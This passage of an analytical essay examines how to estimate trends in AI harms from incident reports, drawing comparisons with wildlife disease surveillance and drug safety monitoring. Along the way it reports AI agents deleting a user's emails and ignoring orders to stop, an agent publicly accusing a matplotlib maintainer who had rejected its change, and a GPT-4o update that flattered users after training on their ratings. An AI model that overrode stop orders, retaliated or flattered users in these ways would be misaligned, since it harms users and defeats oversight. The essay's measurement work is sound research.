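Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored orders to stop, accounted for 112 posts. Most incidents (516) scored 5. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

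The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts left after the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents per screened post nearly tripled (4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9). A regression over the whole period gives a similar result. After allowing for both kinds of post, incidents grew by about 0.8% a day, or roughly 2.6-fold between the middle of the first month and the middle of the last. Growth like that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test cannot rule out a change in who posts or why.

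The same model, Opus, scored every post, so the scoring standard did not drift. Opus agreed with the joint judgment of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but that test used only 52 posts, too few to detect a small error rate. If Opus wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one screened post in a thousand, about 31 of the first month's 65 incidents would be false, and about 53 of the last month's 319. True incidents would then have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266, while the recorded count rose about fivefold. A steady rate of false alarms would therefore make the rise look smaller than it was.

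### Are posts a fair measure of effort?

Dividing by the number of screened posts treats those posts like the reports of frogs that died of other causes. This is fair if people's willingness to share evidence of real cases grew as fast as their general interest in the subject.

People's willingness to report incidents may have grown faster than the number of posts. If reported incidents had only kept pace with the posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319. About 200 more people posting a screenshot would be enough to explain the difference, and a viral story about deleted emails could plausibly persuade that many. Adjusting for the number of posts could also overcorrect, because more scheming would lead to more discussion. Adjusting deepfake incidents for Google searches has the same problem.

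Growth in the use of agents is probably the larger problem. During these months, companies released several models and tools for agents, which have more chances than chatbots to delete files or ignore a restriction. The number of posts may already reflect overall growth in AI use, because more users write more posts, but it would not reflect a shift from chatbots to agents. If agents' share of AI use doubled, the 2.9-fold rise becomes a rise of about 1.4-fold per agent task. If it tripled, the rate per task hardly changed, and if it quadrupled, the rate fell by more than a quarter.

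*Scheming in the wild* lists greater use of AI agents, more capable models, a stronger tendency to scheme and changes in reporting as possible causes of a rise in reports. It states that its method cannot reliably track how prone models are to scheme. The paper gives no figures for agent use, but developers know how many agent tasks they run each month and could use those counts to narrow down the causes.

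### The count in July 2026

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

July's 300 incidents came to just under ten a day, about the same rate as in the 32 days to 12 March, although July may have been a record for a calendar month. June's rate must have been about half of July's. Incidents grew by about 47% a month over the original study, and at that pace July would have had more than 1,800. The later counts therefore suggest that incidents fell after March and then rose again, rather than climbing steadily.

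This comparison holds only if the Observatory was still counting cases the same way. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory still relies on posts on X, and that software developers posted most of this year's cases. It is unclear whether the search terms and scoring stayed the same. A stricter scoring model could make real growth look like a plateau. Interpreting the jump from June to July would also require knowing how many posts the Observatory screened each month.

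The OECD monitor recorded the news coverage of July's 300 cases as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Trends in the monitor's entries therefore partly reflect the number of articles about incident trends. The OECD also notes that incidents have gained media attention but fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if AI became safer or if newspapers wrote more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

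### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Direct measurement is the best evidence. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a range, but gives no estimate if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100.

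The result is one of four labels, or "unclassifiable" if the data are too weak:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

This method works best for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, which makes it less likely that the share reported changes much from year to year. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator.

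In another case, Mengesha and colleagues declined to give a trend for data breaches caused by AI-enabled cyberattacks at large financial firms. In a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects chance and changes in which organisations supplied data to Verizon. Exposure was also unknown, because nobody records how many attacks fail.

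### Did chatbots become safer for people at risk of suicide?

Mengesha and colleagues had no direct measurement for conversations about suicide and self-harm, so they multiplied their estimate of how many such conversations Americans had by the estimated share of bad answers from ChatGPT's default model. That share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Estimated harm grew 1.7-fold, from 2.4 to 4 million conversations, while exposure tripled. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, which is 0.56 times its earlier level. The paper gives this calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction should be 1.7/3. The printed answer is nearly right, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that the rate fell.

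Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's tests of its newer models, and doubling every user number would not change it.

The yearly totals also hide a fall within 2025. Between July and December, estimated exposure grew by about half, while the share of bad answers fell from 60% to 8%. By these figures, December had about a fifth as many harmful conversations as July, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cannot show a rise and fall within a period.

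The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the shares of bad answers only on challenging conversations. This would not affect the trend if both years' totals were too high by the same factor, but a developer may improve its model most on the difficult cases it tests. If only a tenth of relevant conversations were challenging, and both the old and new models gave bad answers in 3% of the rest, the overall rate would be 8.7% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025. Harm per conversation would have fallen by about 30% instead of 44%, and there would have been roughly 350,000 harmful conversations in 2024 instead of 2.4 million.

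The calculation also assumes that every company's chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. If the others had stayed at 60%, the rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. The rate falls under each of these assumptions, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

Mengesha and colleagues simulated the possible results if each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". It treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate was based on the exposure estimate, so a mistake in the number of users would affect both and cancel out in the rate. The weights therefore include some uncertainty that does not apply to the rate. The factor of two for harm is also only a rough judgment.

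### An index for insurers

Trout and colleagues asked whether advanced AI became more reliable per use between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index averages four series, which are entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts it banned. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models. The incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%.

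Trout and colleagues note that growing public attention to AI leads to more reports, but that journalists may cover fewer individual failures as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much larger, but they correct for neither. If they are right, the database entries make the improvement look bigger than it was. In the extreme case, if the share of failures entering the index had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, there would have been no improvement per use.

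The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that each left out one or two series. This shows that no single series is responsible for the fall, but the test cannot detect a bias that several series share. For example, customers who have grown used to AI mistakes may neither call a journalist nor hire a lawyer.

The size of the fall also depends on the comparison. Database entries roughly doubled while companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This second figure may instead understate the fall in harm, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations. Many of these actions also record harm that the company prevented.

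Scheming could increase over four months even if these problems as a whole improve over two years. Agents could be a small part of total use and still account for most of the posts about scheming.

### When nobody knows how the bias has changed

An upper limit on how much more likely users have become to report harm can be enough to show that harm is rising. Suppose that reports quadruple while exposure doubles, and complaints about outages suggest that users have become at most 1.5 times as willing to complain. If that limit also applies to harmful answers, and users have become no better at noticing them, harmful answers have become at least a third more common (4 ÷ 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33).

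Without such a limit, a count can establish only a minimum number of cases, and only after someone has verified them. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the harm described in the AI Incident Database's entries on chatbots and self-harm, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting only individual cases gives a minimum of 2 in 2024 and 6 in 2025.

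The 698 scheming incidents are not a verified minimum either, because the evidence for most of them is a model's interpretation of a screenshot. The matplotlib case is much better documented, because the maintainer published his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions.

Verified reports give only a minimum number of cases, so an increase in them does not prove that harm has increased. Two verified cases one year and six the next could mean that 1,000 people were harmed in the first year and 500 in the second. Without knowing the reporting rate, a developer can show an increase only if the later minimum exceeds a maximum for the earlier period, which it can estimate from a random sample of logs. Suppose it reviews 100,000 random conversations in January and finds no harmful ones. If its reviewers would have recognised the harm, it can be 95% confident that the rate was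 below 3 in 100,000, or fewer than 300 cases per 10 million conversations. If it then verifies 500 separate complaints from 10 million conversations in July, the harm has almost certainly become more common, whatever the reporting rate. If it verifies only 200, the harm could have become more common, become less common or stayed the same.

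## Where does the comparison with wildlife fail?

Every correction so far treats a harmful conversation like a carcass that somebody could find and a laboratory could test. AI harms differ from carcasses in several ways, and each difference invalidates a particular correction. Most of these problems can be at least partly fixed.

### Harms that leave nothing to find

A user whom a chatbot has flattered or deceived may not realise that anything is wrong, whereas anyone who walks past a dead crow can see it. A better complaint form won't lead users to report problems they haven't noticed.

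Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured a harm of this kind. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were keener to use it again.

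None of the users could have reported this effect, because it shows up only when the averages of the two groups are compared. A man who decides not to apologise to his brother cannot know what he would have decided after talking to the other version of the AI. His brother never saw the conversation, so he can't report it either. As with the thumbs-up ratings of Claude, users gave more approval to the more harmful behaviour.

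Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 harms that users can notice and 1,000 that they can't.

| | Noticeable | Unnoticeable | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a report | 2% | 0% | 1% on average |
| Expected reports | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Harms that users cannot notice produce no reports, so the developer receives only the 20 reports of noticeable harms. Dividing 20 by the 2% reporting rate gives 1,000 harms, half the true number. Weighting the reports cannot recover the other 1,000, just as it could not account for zebra that died far from any road. Comparing two lists of reports also fails, because the unnoticeable harms appear on neither list.

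Dividing the number of reports by the 1% average would give the right total. But the developer can learn that average only from a source that finds unnoticeable harms without users' help. The average also stays correct only while the mix of harms stays the same. If unnoticeable harms doubled to 2,000, the developer would still receive 20 reports and estimate 2,000 harms, when the true total was 3,000.

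Biologists have a similar problem with animals that carry an infection without symptoms. People don't report ducks that look healthy, but biologists can still find the virus by trapping live ducks and testing them. Reviewing a random sample of logs can likewise find harmful AI behaviour that users don't report, provided that the reviewer can recognise the harm from the text.

Reviewers can count sycophantic answers but not their consequences. Cheng and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Measuring how such answers affect people requires an experiment with a comparison group, which Cheng and colleagues also ran. A developer could count sycophantic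 answers in its logs and use an experiment to estimate their average effect, but it still could not tell which users had been harmed.

### No laboratory test for harm

A boar either carries the tuberculosis bacterium or doesn't, so if one test misses an infection, a better test can detect it. But experts may all read an AI's answer to a suicidal user and still disagree about whether it was harmful.

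For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists shared a scoring guide, but their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong judgment matters most.

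Some psychiatrists rated consistently more harshly than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the disagreement was not random. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. More psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable but would not show which philosophy was right.

Correcting for a classifier's mistakes requires someone to know which flags are mistakes, so the correction fails when reviewers disagree about what is harmful. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations. Each calls 60 of them harmful, but only 10 conversations are on both lists. The reviewers agree on 90% of the conversations, and both estimate the prevalence at 6%. But the prevalence is 1% if both reviewers must call a conversation harmful for it to count, and 11% if one is enough.

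The problem remains when software replaces the reviewers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples they labelled from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers used in safety research, even when both models came from the same family.

Narrower questions help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who had practised with its scoring guide. Language models that used the guide agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The material and the measure of agreement may differ from those of Jafari and colleagues, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers word the question. However,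 a narrow question can miss what matters. Two clinicians may agree that an answer included a helpline number but disagree about whether it made the user safer.

Agreement between reviewers can also change with the model. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated how harmful four models' answers were. Their agreement was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A developer that measured its reviewers' reliability on an old model would therefore have to measure it again on a new one.

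People who classify published incidents have the same difficulty. When two of Jiao and colleagues' coders independently classified 150 incidents involving children, their agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm, below the conventional threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. It was 0.58 on whether to mark a case as a plausible worst case, the label for harm that the reports could not confirm. Counts of incidents by severity are therefore less reliable than counts by type of harm.

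A dead boar is one case, but it can be unclear how many cases of harmful AI behaviour there are. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. If two databases chose differently, nobody could count the incidents they shared, so capture and recapture would fail.

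A single estimate is best given as a range, such as 1% to 11%, along with the definition used. Trends are easier to measure, because a reviewer who stays equally strict affects both years' estimates in the same way. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, since its tools keep changing. But a developer that still has last year's conversations can rate a sample of them again under the new definition.

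### When one update reaches everyone

Swine fever has to pass from boar to boar, so an outbreak takes time to grow. But a developer can change a chatbot's answers for all its users within two days, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

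User approval had misled the company twice. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, which it believes probably made the model more sycophantic. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

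OpenAI also monitored user feedback that weekend, so complaints may have helped expose the fault that the ratings had hidden. An average rating can rise even while a few people send in alarming transcripts.

An update like this can immediately make a selection ratio wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and users report 2% of them. The update doubles the harmful conversations to 2,000, but the updated model's answers are so agreeable that users now report only 1%. The developer still receives 20 reports, and if ordinary complaints also stay the same, the old ratio gives the same prevalence estimate as before. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, whereas the carcass formula for Wisconsin's wolves worked for several years before it failed.

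Shared updates also make sample size a less reliable guide to accuracy. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful on most days, but 1% are harmful during the four days after a bad update. If the number of conversations is the same each day, the average over 30 days is 0.22%. A developer that samples a million conversations on one ordinary day will estimate 0.1% with a tiny margin of error, and sampling ten million that day would shrink the margin without bringing the estimate closer to 0.22%. Sampling 35,000 conversations every day would require about a million in total and give an estimate close to 0.22%. It would also reveal the bad days, which would have about 350 harmful conversations each instead of 35.

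The formula for the chance of finding at least one case also gives too high a figure, as it does when all the infected boar live in one valley. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong dose in the same confident words, and one of them doesn't notice the mistake, the others may not notice it either.

But identical faults also make a single report more useful. Paeth and colleagues note that a popular model with even a small chance of inventing facts can affect thousands of people in much the same way, and the AI Incident Database has proposed grouping such repeats as variants of one incident. Once a user reports one case, the developer can search its logs for the others and correct the fault for everyone. The developer also knows when each version went live, whereas biologists have to estimate the start of an outbreak from decayed carcasses.

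### How reporting changes the reports

A news story about bird flu may lead people to report more dead gannets, but it doesn't change how many die. Publicity about a medicine can affect both the reports and what patients experience.

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) found that reports of side effects rose from 6 a month before any news coverage to about 26 a month after newspaper stories, and to 79 a month while a television channel was running its own stories. They attribute much of the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice it more or start to feel it. News about chatbots that encourage delusions could likewise lead users to reinterpret old conversations.

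The New Zealand data also provide a test of using ordinary complaints to correct for publicity. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose 60-fold, from 0.4 to 24 a month. Combined reports of three side effects that the stories did not mention (dizziness, irritability and withdrawal symptoms) rose 20-fold, from 0.8 to 16 a month. A researcher who used those three to correct for publicity would conclude that suicidal thoughts had become three times as common.

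The ratio is rough because the monthly figures before the coverage come from only two reports of suicidal thoughts and four of the other effects. MacKrill and colleagues also think the coverage may have caused some suicidal thoughts. Still, publicity seems to have increased reports of the harm it named more than reports of other harms, so a random sample of logs is a better check while a chatbot is in the news.

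Official warnings can have a similar effect. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in reports of hair loss among people taking semaglutide and tirzepatide, two diabetes and weight-loss drugs, around the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) flagged it as a possible side effect. An AI company that discloses a fault may therefore receive more complaints about it than a competitor that doesn't.

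Developers also fix what users complain about. In the earlier example with 1,000 noticeable and 1,000 unnoticeable harms, suppose the developer eliminates 90% of the noticeable ones. Reports fall by 90%, from 20 to 2, but total harms fall by only 45%, from 2,000 to 1,100. Most of the remaining harms are of the kind nobody reports. Training a model on user ratings can make this worse, because it discourages the harms users dislike and may encourage the ones they enjoy. After a fix, a developer should therefore look for the remaining harms in a random sample instead of waiting for complaints.

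Some reports may be staged. A user can tell a chatbot to play a murderous robot, then post a screenshot that leaves out the instruction. Someone could also plant a dead boar, but a laboratory test would still show whether it had swine fever. Outsiders often have no such test for a screenshot, although a developer can search its logs for the original conversation. A link to the full chat is better evidence than a screenshot of part of it.

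The people who report wildlife also respond to money and publicity. French hunters' associations have to pay for tuberculosis tests in some districts, and the Swiss sent in more dead birds once bird flu was in the news. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that a reporting system for AI must give people and companies reasons to take part. They warn that vague or very broad duties could discourage reports or bring in so much poor data that the useful reports are hard to find. They recommend making reports compulsory for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. A narrow legal duty would probably also keep the reporting probability steadier from year to year, making trends easier to interpret.

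### What developers can count

A chatbot's conversations are easier to count than wild animals. Biologists in Catalonia had only a rough estimate of the number of boar, but a chatbot's developer can count its conversations by day, country and model version. Exposure therefore need not be an unknown in the basic equation.

Logs also last longer than carcasses. Anthropic found the false murder tip 72 days after its model had sent it, by which time nearly any dead crow would have disappeared. If a developer learns of a new kind of harm today, it can search for earlier cases in any conversations it has kept from last year.

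This advantage does not apply to every kind of AI. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But employers do not have to disclose when AI helps to screen someone, and vendors do not report how many decisions their software influences. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, either. For harms like these, researchers know as little about exposure as biologists do for many wild animals.

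### Is drug safety a better comparison?

AI harms resemble the side effects of medicines more than wildlife disease in several ways. Patients can notice and report side effects, as users can with AI harms, while wild animals cannot report their own illness. Sales of a medicine give a rough measure of exposure. Doctors often cannot tell whether a medicine caused a problem, just as it may be unclear whether a chatbot's advice led to a user's illness.

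The FDA warns against estimating rates from drug reports, and notes that publicity and a drug's time on the market can influence the number of reports. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says that improved reporting is the likely cause of the rising totals in the agency's database. In Europe, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, much of the increase in reports seems to consist of non-serious reports from patients and others who are not health professionals, after legal changes that took effect from 2012. A new complaint button or reporting law for AI could produce a similar rise without any change in harm.

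Drug researchers have measured underreporting far more often than AI researchers have. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median underreporting rate was 94%, or one report for about every 17 side effects. But in the middle half of the studies the rate ranged from 82% to 98%, or one report for about every 6 to 50 side effects, so a developer that applied the median to its own user reports could be badly wrong.

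Severe drug reactions often go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away from the body. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study that found 674 episodes in Canada over six years. Only 4% of them had reached the national monitoring programme. AI databases may likewise be missing most of the deaths in which a chatbot played a part.

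Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, used sales figures and active follow-up to study two kinds of eye drops made by their employer. The company had received 75 reports of side effects from its glaucoma drops over about five and a half years, during which it sold 195 million daily doses. It also telephoned 246 patients in Peru who used the drops, three times each over 60 days, and found 94 side effects.

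For the same number of doses of the glaucoma drops, the telephone calls found about 16,600 times as many side effects as the reports did. For the company's artificial tears, they found about 28,000 times as many. Multiplying the 75 reports for the glaucoma drops by 17, the factor from the review, would give about 1,250 side effects, whereas the rate from the calls implies about 1.2 million.

Much of this gap probably comes from what counted as a side effect. All 94 in the telephone study were mild, and 76 were eye irritation, which the label already mentioned and few people would bother to report. The comparison is also weaker because the reports came from 13 countries and the calls from one, and some of the doses sold may never have been used. A developer that asked users about every misleading answer could likewise find that almost nobody reports harm, while a study of serious injuries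 might find a much higher reporting rate.

Reporting rates also varied between side effects of the same medicine. Eye irritation made up 81% of the side effects in the telephone study but only 25% of those in the reports, so other side effects were about 12 times as likely as irritation to be reported. A single correction factor would make irritation look much rarer than it is. But the reports included two severe reactions, while the telephone study of only 246 patients found none. A small active sample can measure common harms well but still miss rare ones that appear in reports.

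Drug safety is a poor guide to AI in two ways. A medicine usually keeps the same ingredients for years, so a telephone study stays useful for longer than a measurement of a chatbot that changes every few months. People who suffer a medicine's side effects have also usually taken it, whereas many victims of generative AI never used the system.

The telephone calls are still worth copying. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* says that researchers might be able to calculate incidence from reports if they have enough data on a drug's use. But as the eye drops show, sales figures do not reveal how many side effects people fail to report. A developer could contact a random sample of consenting users a few weeks after they asked for medical or personal advice, and ask what they did and what happened. This would find some harms that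 occur after a conversation ends, which logs miss. It would not find harms that users do not recognise, as with the man who is still sure that he owes his brother no apology.
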